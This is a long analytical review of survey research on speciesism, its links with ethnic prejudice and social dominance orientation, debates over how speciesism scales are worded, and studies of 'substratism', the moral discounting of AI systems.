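The judgement closest to moral standing, whether conventional meat is morally acceptable, is one of the three that did not survive. Most of the surviving ones concern diet and feelings about food, which could reflect custom as much as low regard for animals. A Dutch pensioner who has always eaten sausage may resent both a lentil substitute and the changes in his neighbourhood without having a firm opinion on what pigs are owed.

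The first step in the argument, that speciesism is linked to prejudice against people, is therefore well supported, but the link is small. The correlation is usually between 0.2 and 0.4 with full questionnaires and around 0.1 with cruder measures. It appears in large representative samples, and age, sex, education and politics do not fully explain it.

### How much of the link SDO accounts for

In all four samples that Dhont and colleagues collected, social dominance orientation (SDO) was more closely related to speciesism and to ethnic prejudice than those two attitudes were to each other.

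| Sample | People | Speciesism and prejudice | SDO and prejudice | SDO and speciesism | Speciesism and prejudice, controlling for SDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 191 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Belgium | 118 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Britain | 198 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| United States | 573 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Pooled | 1,080 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Even the 0.12 that remains in the Canadian sample is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 191 people.

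In the other three countries, as in Canada, neither ethnic prejudice nor speciesism fully explained the other's correlation with SDO. When Dhont and colleagues controlled for either one, SDO still correlated with the other at between 0.28 and 0.50.

In the pooled data, controlling for SDO reduces the correlation between speciesism and ethnic prejudice from 0.24 to 0.06, so SDO accounts for about three quarters of the link. Dhont and colleagues conclude that no significant link remains, but the 95% confidence interval for the remaining correlation runs from −0.004 to 0.116, so a small link is more likely than none.

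The country figures are not strictly comparable. For Canada and the United States, Dhont and colleagues estimated correlations between latent variables, which correct for random error in the questionnaires. For Belgium and Britain they used raw scores, which make correlations look weaker. The correction probably mattered for the American sample, which answered only four SDO items.

Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) is the obvious alternative to SDO as an explanation for the link between speciesism and ethnic prejudice. Speciesism correlated with RWA at 0.29 in Belgium, 0.24 in Britain and 0.29 in the United States. Based on partial correlations calculated from the published figures, controlling for RWA alone would reduce the correlation between speciesism and ethnic prejudice to about 0.19 in Belgium, 0.14 in Britain and 0.15 in the United States. Controlling for SDO reduces it to 0.13, 0.00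 and 0.04. RWA would therefore explain part of the link, but SDO explains more of it in every sample.

When Dhont and colleagues put social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) into one model, SDO predicted speciesism in Belgium with a standardized coefficient of 0.34. The coefficient for RWA was 0.11, which was not significant. The British coefficients were 0.33 and 0.10. The results for ethnic prejudice differed more between the two countries. In Belgium, RWA predicted it better than SDO did (0.43 against 0.33), but in Britain RWA added almost nothing. The Belgian sample was small, and Dhont and colleagues suggest that differences in political context might explain the variation.

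RWA was more clearly related to feelings about vegetarians. In the British and American surveys, respondents rated statements such as "The rise of vegetarianism poses a threat to our country's cultural customs". Agreement correlated with ethnic prejudice at about 0.3 in both countries, and controlling for SDO and the other ideological measures reduced this to about 0.1. RWA predicted this sense of threat even after Dhont and colleagues controlled for SDO. In the American data, once they also controlled for threat and political orientation, people higher in RWA were slightly less speciesist. This reversal is uncertain because RWA and conservatism correlated at 0.72 in that sample, and regression cannot reliably separate the effects of traits that overlap so much.

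Conservatism also correlated with speciesism at 0.39 among the Americans, almost exactly as strongly as SDO did, and still predicted speciesism after Dhont and colleagues controlled for SDO and RWA. They attribute this to people seeing animal rights as a left-wing cause, which leads some conservatives to oppose it and some liberals to support it. If so, some of the connection between racism and speciesism could come from people adopting all the opinions that go with their political side.

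The American survey by Caviola and colleagues included more possible connectors:

| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | Controlling for SDO |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | −0.46 | −0.31 |
| SDO | 0.42 | |
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Conservatism | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| System justification | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.17 | 0.05 |
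| RWA | 0.14 | −0.08 |

Empathic concern is a tendency to feel for people in trouble, and system justification is a tendency to see society as fair. Controlling for SDO made the links between speciesism and most of the other measures non-significant, but the links with sexism and empathic concern remained significant. The link with racism almost disappeared, as SD-HARM predicts.

The apparently strong support for SD-HARM in the racism result may partly reflect how similar the SDO and racism questionnaires are. For SDO to remove the whole correlation of 0.32, SDO and racism must have correlated at about 0.32 ÷ 0.42, or roughly 0.75, which is extremely high for two separate attitudes. If the two questionnaires largely measure the same thing in White and other American respondents, controlling for SDO also removes most of the racism, and the disappearance of the link is weaker evidence about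 the cause.

An older criticism of SDO makes this more plausible. Michael Schmitt and colleagues argued in 2003 that people answer questions about "groups" with a particular group in mind, so their scores reflect attitudes to that group. An American who reads that some groups are inferior may think of race. Dhont and colleagues reply that SDO also predicts attitudes to animals, and few people would have animals in mind when they answer. This is fair evidence against the claim that SDO measures only attitudes to one group, but it does not rule out a large overlap with racism.

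Part of the remaining correlation of 0.20 between speciesism and sexism may be due to gender, because Caviola and colleagues controlled for SDO but not for gender in this analysis. Men scored about 0.9 points higher than women on the seven-point speciesism scale, and Jaeger notes that men often show more prejudice against marginalized groups too.

Empathic concern had the strongest correlation with speciesism in the table, and controlling for SDO reduced it only to −0.31. Caviola and colleagues treat empathic concern as a separate route to caring about animals. It might also come earlier in the causal chain, if people who feel little for others in trouble come to accept hierarchy more easily. SDO would then be a step between low empathy and speciesism, and a theory that started with SDO would miss an earlier cause.

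A general liking for hierarchy does not fully capture people's views about the rank of animals. In two surveys of British adults, Krings and colleagues asked how much moral concern people felt they owed to particular species. In the first survey, of 196 people, those with stronger human supremacy beliefs felt less concern for every type of animal, especially food animals such as pigs and turkeys. Respondents who scored low on these beliefs rated pets 0.7 points above food animals on a seven-point scale, while those who scored high rated them 1.3 points above. The second survey controlled for SDO, and human supremacy beliefs still predicted how far people separated high-status from low-status animals.

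Researchers also describe Jackson's 2019 student survey differently. Krings and colleagues write that SDO explained the relation between speciesism and attitudes to low-status groups, while Jaeger points out that a significant link remained after controlling for SDO. Both can be true if controlling for SDO removed much of the correlation but left a small part, which is also the most natural reading of the pooled data from Dhont and colleagues.

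The connection between SDO and attitudes to animals is less contested. In the two studies in *Social dominance orientation predicts lower moral condemnation of causing harm to animals* (2021), people higher in SDO judged harm to animals less severely. It remains uncertain how much of the overlap between speciesism and other prejudices SDO accounts for. It appears to account for most of the overlap with ethnic prejudice and about half of the overlap with sexism, which only Caviola and colleagues measured alongside SDO.

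### Choosing between animals and people

Attitude scales let respondents be generous to everyone. In their last two studies, Caviola and colleagues instead made people choose whom to help, and social dominance orientation (SDO) predicted those choices poorly.

In the first study, 140 Americans divided 100 points between two charities, and the experimenters donated $100 in proportion to the answers. On average, participants gave 68 points to a charity for humans and 32 to one for animals. They gave 72 to severely mentally disabled humans and 28 to chimpanzees, even though they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent. They gave 69 to dogs and 31 to pigs.

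Speciesism predicted all three allocations of money after Caviola and colleagues controlled for demographics, SDO, empathy and beliefs about intelligence and suffering. It explained a further 17% of the variation in the choice between humans and animals and a further 7% in each of the other two. SDO, a preference for hierarchy among human groups, may make people more speciesist on average, but it predicted none of the three allocations.

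The other study took place in person with 99 students at a British university. Each could open one of two sealed envelopes and spend time giving feedback on a charity's campaign. One charity sought legal rights for chimpanzees and the other provided shelter for homeless people. As expected, the 66 students who chose the homelessness charity scored higher on speciesism than the 33 who chose the chimpanzee charity (3.3 versus 2.7 on the seven-point scale).

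But the students who chose the chimpanzees also scored higher on SDO, at 2.7 against 2.1, and lower on empathic concern. If one disposition made people callous towards both animals and disadvantaged humans, those who sided with animals should have been less supportive of hierarchy. Caviola and colleagues found the result puzzling and advise against giving it much weight, because SDO scores were strongly skewed in this sample and an online pilot with 51 people showed no such difference.

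The forced choice may also explain part of the result, because students who care about everyone and students who care about nobody must both leave one envelope closed. This removes much of the effect of a general disposition and leaves what is specific to each cause. A weak common factor allows for many people who are indignant about a chimpanzee in a cage but unmoved by a man sleeping in a doorway.

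At the end, the students could take a meat snack or a vegetarian one. The 26 who took meat scored higher on speciesism (3.5) than the 72 who did not (3.0). When Caviola and colleagues controlled for the other measures, speciesism narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor of snack choice.

### What people infer from someone's speciesism

In 2019, Everett and colleagues instead studied what people conclude about someone they know to be speciesist. According to Jaeger's summary, participants expected a person with speciesist attitudes to be less supportive of gay, Black and women's rights. This finding cannot show whether that expectation is accurate.

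The surveys suggest that guessing from a person's speciesism whether they are sexist would be right somewhat more often than chance. Caviola and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between speciesism and sexism. At that correlation, about 63 of every 100 people who are above average on speciesism are also above average on sexism, and the guess would be wrong for the other 37.

Even so, people seem reluctant to see speciesism as a cause of other prejudices. In another study, Costello and Hodson asked undergraduates whether the way people think about animals contributes to prejudice against humans, and Dhont and colleagues report that the students actively resisted the idea. The two findings are compatible, since a person can treat speciesism as a sign of someone's politics without believing that it makes anyone racist.

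Such expectations could help create the correlation. If people think concern for animals belongs with feminism and anti-racism, those who identify with these causes have a reason to adopt that concern, and those who dislike them have a reason to reject it. This would connect the attitudes without any deeper disposition, and the connection would probably vary with each country's politics.

### Why these surveys cannot order the causes

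SD-HARM holds that SDO leads people to be both racist and speciesist. At least two other accounts predict exactly the same correlations:

- Racism makes people favour hierarchy in general, and favouring hierarchy then makes them speciesist.
- Contempt for animals makes people favour hierarchy in general, and favouring hierarchy then makes them racist.

Under all three accounts, controlling for SDO should reduce the correlation between racism and speciesism to zero if nothing else connects the two attitudes. A survey that finds this pattern therefore cannot show which account is correct, however large its sample.

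The data do rule out one possibility, that racism and speciesism are unrelated attitudes that each separately raise SDO. If that were so, they would be uncorrelated in the whole sample and negatively correlated among people with the same SDO score, because someone who reached that score without much racism would tend to have got there through speciesism. In the surveys, they correlate positively overall and hardly at all after controlling for SDO.

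The statistical models of Dhont and colleagues cannot settle the matter either. Their core models include every possible path between SDO, speciesism and ethnic prejudice, so they would fit any set of correlations perfectly. The models estimate the size of each path, but their fit could not have counted against the theory. Dhont and colleagues also tested the drop in the correlation and found that it was larger than chance would produce in every country. They note that this test is equivalent to mediation analysis, which treats a variable as a step between a cause and its effect. The same calculation therefore supports SDO both as a common source and as an intermediate step.

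Some evidence suggests that SDO is partly an outcome. Dhont and colleagues cite studies that followed people over time and found that more contact with other ethnic groups lowered SDO. Someone who befriends a colleague from an immigrant family may first warm to immigrants and only later become less supportive of hierarchy. Dhont and colleagues also cite a study in which the children of parents high in SDO held stronger human supremacy beliefs. Upbringing could pass on views about people, animals and rank together, without any of these views causing the others.

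There is little longitudinal evidence on attitudes to animals. Leite, Dhont and Hodson followed 219 Americans for 16 months. According to their abstract, reproduced on the food-research website TABLE, human supremacy beliefs had longitudinal effects on whether people excluded animals from moral concern. This helps to show which of the two attitudes comes first, but it leaves open whether SDO came before either of them and whether racism played any part.

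The samples limit the conclusions too. Most respondents were Western, and young women made up a large share of the Canadian, Belgian and British samples. Dhont and colleagues also excluded ethnic minorities from their British and American analyses and non-Belgians from the Belgian one, because they wanted to measure attitudes to outgroups. Their results therefore describe majority populations and provide little evidence on whether a Black American who endorses speciesism is also likely to be prejudiced against, for example, Latinos. Jaeger's European data include non-Western countries such as Russia and Azerbaijan, but the survey did not measure SDO, so researchers cannot use it to test SDO's role there.

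The second link, that SDO accounts for the connection between speciesism and prejudice, thus has good support as a statistical description of ethnic prejudice in a few Western countries, but much weaker support as a causal claim. The causal order matters for anyone who hopes to change these attitudes. Dhont and colleagues suggest that lowering SDO would reduce both ethnic prejudice and speciesism, which follows if SDO causes both. If ethnic prejudice comes first and raises SDO, lowering SDO should reduce speciesism but not ethnic prejudice. If speciesism comes first, lowering SDO should reduce ethnic prejudice but not speciesism. And if low empathy causes all three, a programme that changed only people's views on hierarchy might do little to reduce either prejudice.

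## Whether speciesism scales measure prejudice

Correlations between speciesism and prejudice against people are only as informative as the questionnaires they are based on. The most widely used speciesism questionnaire consists mostly of statements about what people may do to animals, rather than about whether an animal's pain counts as much as a human's. In 2026, psychologists argued about this in two comments in *Psychology of Human-Animal Intergroup Relations*.

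### One word for several attitudes

Schenk, Agranov and colleagues opened the exchange in February 2026 with *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*. They argue that psychologists use "speciesism" as an umbrella term and risk a jingle fallacy, the mistake of treating different things as the same because they share a name. Some studies measure moral concern for animals, others approval of practices such as animal testing, and others belief in human superiority. Studies also differ in which animals they cover and whether they compare animals with humans or with one another.

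These attitudes need not go together. A woman might oppose fur farming, love her dog, eat pork and believe a human life is worth more than any animal's. She would look unprejudiced on a questionnaire about fur and speciesist on one about human superiority. Schenk and colleagues also cite evidence that some interventions reduce harmful behaviour towards animals without changing people's speciesist views.

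Two speciesism scales can give quite different results. A Turkish scale has 15 statements on human superiority, "protective" speciesism and the use of animal names as insults. *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* reports that it correlated at 0.57 with another established speciesism scale, so the two share only about a third of their variance.

Schenk and colleagues want a questionnaire that covers many species and measures both the moral worth people assign to them and their support for harmful practices. Bradley, Mennie and colleagues (2020), in *Some animals are more equal than others*, had already developed a similar questionnaire about the uses of animals, which 483 people completed. It varies both the species and the purpose, so a person can accept medical research on one animal and reject it on another. Overall scores correlated highly with those on an older attitude scale, but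 the new questionnaire gave a more detailed picture.

Piazza replied in August in a paper with the same main title, *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*. He agreed that the word now covers too much but drew the opposite conclusion. He wants psychologists to return to Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives the same interest the same weight whoever has it. Suppose a horse and its rider each break a leg and are in equal pain, and a helper must choose which to treat first. She is speciesist in Singer's sense if she picks the rider simply because he is human, but not if she picks him because he is also terrified of losing his job and so has more at stake.

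Piazza's main reason is that psychologists want to know what causes people to exploit animals. A speciesism scale full of questions about exploitation cannot test whether speciesism is one of the causes, because it already measures the effect. It would be like studying whether anxiety causes insomnia with an anxiety questionnaire that is mostly about sleep.

Piazza's narrower measure is more useful for testing whether speciesism shares a cause with racism, since the theory is about discounting a being because of its group. But researchers could combine the two proposals by including a section on equal interests in a questionnaire like the one Schenk and colleagues describe, provided they scored that section separately.

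### What the six statements cover

Caviola and colleagues built the Speciesism Scale from a pool of 27 statements, which they gave to 1,108 Americans. The table lists each statement's loading on the common factor in that survey.

| Statement, in short | Loading | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Humans may use animals however they want | 0.74 | Use |
| Keeping animals in circuses is acceptable | 0.70 | Use |
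| Animals always count for less than humans | 0.64 | Moral worth |
| Medical experiments are acceptable on animals even if nobody would do them on a human | 0.60 | Use, compared with humans |
| Trading animals like possessions is acceptable | 0.55 | Use |
| Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights | −0.53 | Rights |

By Piazza's count, five of the six statements are about approval of using animals, and only the one about animals counting for less is a judgement about equality. This is a little harsh, because the chimpanzee statement is about legal rights, and the one about experiments compares animals with any human, including humans whose mental abilities are no greater than the animal's. That comes close to isolating species as the reason for treating them differently. A more generous count would be three statements on use, two on equality and one on rights, so equality would still be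 in the minority.

The original pool contained statements closer to Singer's principle, such as that reducing pain in animals is as important as reducing it in humans, and that some beings matter more just because of their species. Caviola and colleagues put the second on their shortlist of ten but dropped it because it overlapped with the statement that animals always count for less. They left the first off the shortlist, although it had a larger factor loading than two statements in the final scale.

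Caviola and colleagues also set aside the statements about food. Answers to these formed a second factor, which they call ethical vegetarianism, and it correlated with the speciesism factor at −0.35. The final scale therefore has nothing about meat, milk or fish, so someone who eats meat every day but dislikes circuses and animal testing can get a low speciesism score.

Caviola and colleagues can reply that the six statements fit a single factor very well in three separate samples. People who agree with one statement therefore tend to agree with the others, but that does not make the statements interchangeable. If the statement about animals counting for less and the one about using them however we want shared only the general factor, their loadings would imply a correlation of about 0.47 (0.64 × 0.74). Many people must therefore accept one and reject the other.

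### Overlap with general attitudes to animals

Piazza also cites statistical evidence from a 2021 Spanish study by Suárez-Yera and colleagues. They found that the Speciesism Scale correlated so highly with the Animal Attitude Scale, an older measure of how far people support using animals, that the two could barely be separated. Suárez Yera's 2020 thesis on the Spanish adaptation of both scales, *Conceptualización y Medida del Especismo en el Contexto Español*, likewise reports high correlations among 215 people. The thesis presents both scales as measures of general attitudes to animals. If so, a high correlation is to be expected.

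Another Spanish survey, *Reactions against Farm Animal Abuse* (Vera, Ruiz and Martín, 2023), found a weaker link between the two scales. Among its 457 respondents the correlation was −0.54, which means the scales shared 29% of their variance. The correlation is negative because a high score on the attitude scale means a favourable view of animals. Correcting for random error, using the scales' reliabilities (0.84 and 0.77), gives a correlation of about −0.67, or 45% shared variance, which is a large overlap but far from a complete one.

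Vera and colleagues translated the statements themselves and recruited people through students' contacts, so their figure may not be better than the 2021 one. They also dropped the chimpanzee statement because answers to it did not fit the rest. It is the only statement in the scale that a speciesist should disagree with, and some respondents may have misread it.

The same survey included ten cases of farm animal abuse, such as goats locked in a corral without food or water. How seriously people took these cases correlated at 0.42 with the attitude scale and −0.29 with speciesism. Speciesism did not improve the prediction once attitudes were in the model. Ruiz, Vera and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals*, expected both attitudes and speciesism to shape people's personal norms about abuse. In their sample of 624 people in Tenerife, the predictors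 they report are attitudes and perceived social norms.

If the scale measured a separate prejudice, one might expect it to explain something that general attitudes do not. But attitudes to cruelty are a poor test, because most speciesists condemn it too. A farmer can believe that pigs exist to be eaten and still be disgusted by a neighbour who starves his pigs. In the survey by Vera and colleagues, the average severity rating was 8.9 out of 10, so high that differences due to prejudice would be hard to detect.

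The donation experiment by Caviola and colleagues is a better test. Participants read that $10 would spare one individual pain and suffering for a day, whichever charity received it. This equal relief is close to Singer's condition, and speciesism scores still predicted how people divided the money. Whatever its wording, the scale seems to capture some of what Piazza wants to measure.

People may also weigh suffering differently from lives. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* reports that the victim's species affected judgements about killing even after accounting for the mental abilities people perceived in the victim. Judgements about suffering depended mostly on how much people thought the victim could suffer, and species seemed to add less. Many people may therefore be speciesist about lives but much less so about pain, which is the case Singer's definition starts from.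 A single score that combines answers about circuses, trade and moral worth cannot distinguish these two attitudes.

### Shared content with SDO

The theory that a preference for hierarchy connects the prejudices relies on the correlation between speciesism and social dominance orientation (SDO), so the content of the speciesism scale matters. *Social dominance orientation underlies social valuation in a competitive social hierarchy* lists the SDO statement "Some groups of people must be kept in their place." It resembles the claim that humans may use animals however they want, since both give the strong a right over the weak. Someone who likes that sort of language may agree with both without having thought much about people or animals.

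If reactions to such wording accounted for 10% of the variation in each score, they would add 0.10 to the correlation between the two scales. To produce the whole correlation of 0.42 that Caviola and colleagues found, they would have to account for 42% of the variation in both scores, which is hard to believe.

Piazza's remedy would not remove this problem and might make it worse. Several statements in the current SDO scale are in favor of equality between groups. A speciesism scale built around equality would have even more in common with them, so people who like or dislike equality in general would answer both scales similarly.

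*Classic Psychedelics and Human–Animal Relations* uses another speciesism scale, which overlaps with prejudice more directly. Four of its five statements concern whose interests or suffering should come first, including one that Piazza recommends from his own earlier work. The fifth is a proposal to extend basic rights to animals now that minorities and women have them. Someone who resents rights for minorities has a reason to reject this statement even if they love animals, and their answer would help create the correlation between speciesism and racism that researchers report.

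Behaviour is less open to this objection, because eating habits involve no statements about hierarchy. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* cites four studies that link veganism among adults to lower SDO. In Jaeger's Dutch panel, more prejudiced people were less willing to eat meat substitutes. These results suggest that the link between the attitudes is not only due to wording, although veganism may also spread among people who already have egalitarian politics. However, SDO did not predict how participants divided money between humans and animals in the donation experiment.

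A simple check would be to correlate SDO separately with the equality statements and the statements about use. If wording were the main cause, the correlation should be strongest for the statements most like those in the SDO scale. Caviola and colleagues report this correlation only for the total score.

### Mistaking beliefs and dilemmas for values

Two people who care equally about elephants can disagree about circuses because one remembers well-fed animals from her childhood and the other has seen footage of beatings. The first will get a higher speciesism score, although they differ only about the facts. Caviola and colleagues noticed this problem in older scales. One included the statement that most cosmetics research on animals is "unnecessary and invalid", which someone who considers the research valid but cruel can't sensibly answer.

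They removed the worst cases but kept some concrete statements, because people often endorse a principle and then abandon it when it affects something they enjoy. Beliefs about animals still seem to affect the scores. In the donation experiment, people with higher speciesism scores thought animals were less capable of suffering (a correlation of −0.29) and less intelligent (−0.27). The study was not designed to show whether these beliefs lead to higher scores or the reverse.

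Schenk and colleagues would replace a statement like "It is morally wrong to use animals in laboratories" with "It is morally wrong to let animals suffer for human gain". The new version avoids disputes about laboratory conditions. But it is easy to agree with, and it does not mention human suffering, so it cannot show whether someone gives animals less weight than humans. Piazza's suggestions have a similar weakness. One suggested statement is that it is more wrong to kill whales than sharks for food, but someone who believes that whales suffer more could agree and still follow Singer's principle. A stricter statement would specify that both animals suffer equally.

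Forced choices cause a different problem. A dilemma where only a human or an animal can survive has no neutral answer, so every choice looks speciesist. Suppose 60 out of 100 people always save the human, and the other 40 care equally about both and flip a coin. About 80 people will save the human, and about 20 of them will have no preference. An even split would be 50, so the group as a whole favours humans, but it is impossible to tell from one person's answer whether that person does. Schenk and colleagues also point out that someone might save a pig only because it is useful as food.

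They recommend letting people express concern for both or explain their choice. The donation task partly allows this, since participants could have divided the money equally. But giving more for pigs still meant giving less for dogs.

### The moral analogy with racism

Whether speciesism counts as a prejudice also depends on the definition of prejudice. Caviola and colleagues define it broadly, as any attitude, emotion or behaviour that implies some antipathy towards a group. Disgust at rats and disgust at terrorists both count as prejudice under this definition. Macmillan's textbook definition also requires the dislike to be unjustified, so calling speciesism a prejudice in that sense means first arguing that it is wrong to favour humans.

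The usual argument for calling speciesism a prejudice is an analogy with racism. A racist gives less weight to someone's pain because of their race, although race makes no difference to how much the pain hurts. Species in itself makes no difference either, so if racism is wrong for this reason, giving less weight to an animal's pain because of its species seems wrong too. People often answer that humans deserve more because they are more intelligent or can take moral responsibility. Caviola and colleagues reply that most people would value a severely mentally disabled human above a chimpanzee with greater abilities, which suggests that intelligence is not people's real reason.

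Caviola and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan among the critics of the concept, and his view avoids this reply. Kagan argued in 2016 that most people favour persons, roughly beings with self-awareness and plans, rather than humans as such, and that a being that could have been a person may also deserve extra weight. People could then favour a severely disabled human over a chimpanzee without being speciesist, because only the human could have been a person. Another critic, Bernard Williams, thought people may reasonably care more about humans simply because they themselves are human. The obvious objection is that a racist could defend loyalty to his own race in the same way.

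Kagan's view can explain why people in the donation experiment favoured disabled humans over chimpanzees. It does not easily explain why they gave more than twice as much to dogs as to pigs, since neither could have been a person. Participants rated dogs slightly higher than pigs for intelligence (55 against 51 out of 100) and capacity to suffer (91 against 87), but these differences are small compared with the gap in donations.

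A psychological link between speciesism and other prejudices would only slightly strengthen the philosophical case for regarding speciesism as a prejudice, though Caviola and colleagues suggest it would help. Even if people who want longer prison sentences were more racist on average, the right sentence for burglary would not depend on that. Nor would it weaken Kagan's argument if every racist accepted its conclusion, or Singer's if speciesists were unusually kind to other people. A correlation could at most give people a reason to ask whether their preference for humans comes from a liking for hierarchy.

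## Surveys testing whether the same factor predicts attitudes to AI

Social dominance orientation (SDO) accounts for most of the link between speciesism and ethnic prejudice, but it only weakly predicts who denies moral standing to AI systems. In a 2022 study, SDO had a correlation of 0.16 with substratism, compared with 0.42 for speciesism in the American survey by Caviola and colleagues. Studies from 2026 found that substratism was weakly related or unrelated to other prejudices. Surveys do find more concern for AI among people who are concerned for animals, and among liberals than conservatives, but the links that researchers have quantified are small.

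### An early test of SDO

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. Before collecting the data, they publicly registered their predictions, including that people higher in SDO would show less moral consideration for AI. The survey measured SDO with four statements, including "Having some groups on top really benefits everybody", and covered fifteen other traits, beliefs and feelings that might also predict moral consideration.

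There were nine outcomes, among them whether people would join a campaign for AI rights and how much of a $2 bonus they gave away. Pauketat and Anthis set out the full results for three that represent the range:

- how much mind people expected future AIs to have, from 0 to 100
- how broad their moral circle was, based on 12 entities from family members to robots
- how far they excluded AIs from considerations of fairness, from 1 to 7

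The table shows standardized coefficients. Each is the number of standard deviations the outcome changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other variables in the model stay the same. An asterisk marks a result that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In the last column, a positive number means less concern for AI.

| Predictor | Mind in future AIs | Breadth of moral circle | Exclusion of AIs |
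|---|---|---|---|
| SDO | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Identifying as a science-fiction fan | 0.30* | 0.07 | −0.36* |
| Techno-animism | 0.28* | 0.02 | −0.38* |
| Substratism | −0.30* | −0.18 | 0.48* |
| Positive emotions towards AIs | 0.19* | 0.08 | −0.29* |

Techno-animism, the belief that technological objects can have a spirit, was among the strongest and most consistent predictors of concern for AI, along with substratism, science-fiction fandom and positive emotions. Pauketat and Anthis list SDO among the predictors that mattered less than they expected.

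The confidence intervals do not rule out a small effect of SDO, but neither includes an effect as large as that of fandom. In the table's units, the interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.04 for mind in future AIs and from about −0.12 to 0.17 for exclusion.

Pauketat and Anthis added the predictors in groups and checked how much each group improved the model. They added SDO together with science-fiction fandom, and the pair explained a further 8% of the variation in expected mind and a further 11% of the variation in exclusion. The two predictors' contributions can be separated using the published t-statistics (each coefficient divided by its standard error). A predictor's own contribution is t² × (1 − R²) ÷ the residual degrees of freedom, where R² is the share of variation that the model explains. For SDO and expected mind this is 1.38² × 0.82 ÷ 263, or about 0.006, so SDO contributed about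 0.6 of the 8 percentage points and fandom nearly all the rest. For exclusion, SDO contributed practically nothing.

The analysis could hide an effect of SDO, because political orientation was already in the model when SDO was added. SDO overlaps with conservatism, so some of its influence may have been attributed to politics. More conservative participants excluded AIs more, with a coefficient of 0.17, though this narrowly missed significance after correction. If SDO and conservatism correlated at 0.5 in this sample (an invented figure), the simple link between SDO and exclusion would be about 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.10, where 0.02 is the SDO coefficient and 0.16 is the politics coefficient once SDO is in the model. That link would still be weak.

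The moral circle result is poor evidence about AI because only two of the 12 entities were artificial, a robot and an AI. Six were human, including a refugee and a murderer, and four were animals or parts of nature, such as a chicken and a coral reef. Participants placed each entity in one of four zones, worth 3 points at the centre and 0 outside the boundary. Someone who gave full concern to the six humans and none to anything else would score 18, slightly above the sample's average of 17.3.

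SDO's coefficient of −0.02 on this outcome also casts doubt on the whole test. People high in SDO usually devalue groups such as refugees, yet SDO did not predict concern for a list that included a refugee and a person of a different religion. The sample or the four-item scale may therefore have been poorly suited to detecting any effects of SDO. The list also included a murderer and a charity worker, which may have hidden an effect, but this is still a reason not to rely too heavily on the null results for AI.

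Substratism's high coefficient, 0.48, calls for a different caution. One of the six statements used to measure substratism was "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". People who agree with that will naturally deny that fairness applies to artificial beings, since the two views are nearly the same. The coefficient shows that people answer consistently, but it doesn't explain why they hold the opinion.

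Science-fiction fandom is more informative, because being glad to be a fan is not itself a view about what anyone owes to machines. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that stories might lead people to identify with artificial characters or take their perspective. The causation could also run the other way, since people already interested in the inner life of robots have more reason to read novels about them. By contrast, participants who said they related well to machines, a sign of general comfort with technology, were no more concerned for AI than others once the model included the other predictors.

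### The correlation between SDO and substratism

The simple correlation between SDO and substratism avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't control for politics or use a mixed list of targets. Pauketat and Anthis found a correlation of 0.16, lower than they had expected from the research on speciesism, and suggest that SDO and prejudice based on material may be psychologically separate. With 283 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.27, so the true correlation is probably above zero but well below 0.42.

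The comparison with speciesism is fairly close because Caviola and colleagues asked whether "animals always count for less than humans", and the substratism statement replaces the animals with artificial beings. Any resemblance in wording between the SDO scale and these items should therefore affect both correlations in much the same way. Changing the target from animals to machines seems to cut the correlation with SDO by more than half. A difference this large between samples of 242 and 283 people would arise by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons.

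Imprecise questionnaires explain little of the low correlation. Random error in either scale weakens a correlation, and researchers correct for this by dividing the observed value by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The reliability was 0.84 for the SDO items and 0.89 for the substratism items, so the divisor is 0.865. This correction raises a correlation of 0.16 to about 0.19 and one of 0.15 to 0.17.

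The sample might matter more, because it leaned liberal and its average SDO score was only 2.26 on the seven-point scale. A survey with few people who favor hierarchy can understate the correlation between SDO and views of machines. The standard deviation of SDO was 1.27. If it were 1.5 among Americans generally (an invented figure), the usual adjustment for a narrow range would raise the corrected correlation from 0.19 to about 0.22. That is still about half the correlation between SDO and speciesism, which would also rise with the same corrections.

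SDO's correlation of 0.16 with substratism also limits how far it can connect substratism with racism. SDO correlated with ethnic prejudice at 0.46 in the pooled surveys by Dhont and colleagues, so if SDO were the only link, racism and substratism would correlate at about 0.46 × 0.16, or 0.07. The same calculation also gives 0.07 for speciesism and substratism. These values are close to those in the invented one-factor example, where substratism had a loading of only 0.1.

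### A scale built to measure substratism

The 2022 study did not measure racism, sexism or speciesism, so it could test SDO but not whether the prejudices go together. Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Substratism*. They ran five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants in total and developed a questionnaire to measure moral bias against AI.

In their first study, Ladak and colleagues tested a large pool of statements and found that a single dimension described the answers best, which allowed them to shorten the questionnaire to eight statements. Two further studies with new participants confirmed the single dimension. In those studies, substratism correlated with some beliefs and behaviours concerning AI, such as how threatening people found AI and how much they interacted with it. It correlated weakly or not at all with other prejudices and their underlying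 causes. The published abstract does not list these prejudices or causes. It also contains no coefficients, so "weakly" could mean around 0.05 or around 0.2. Ladak and colleagues conclude that substratism has some psychological explanations of its own.

The weak correlations probably don't mean that the questionnaire measures little, because the substratism scale predicted people's choices in the last two studies. People who scored higher were more inclined to put humans ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and in donations to charity, and the scale also predicted who chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. Ladak and colleagues also report that substratism varies widely from person to person, so a lack of variation is unlikely to explain the weak correlations either. It might explain weak correlations in polls where almost everyone rejects legal rights for AI.

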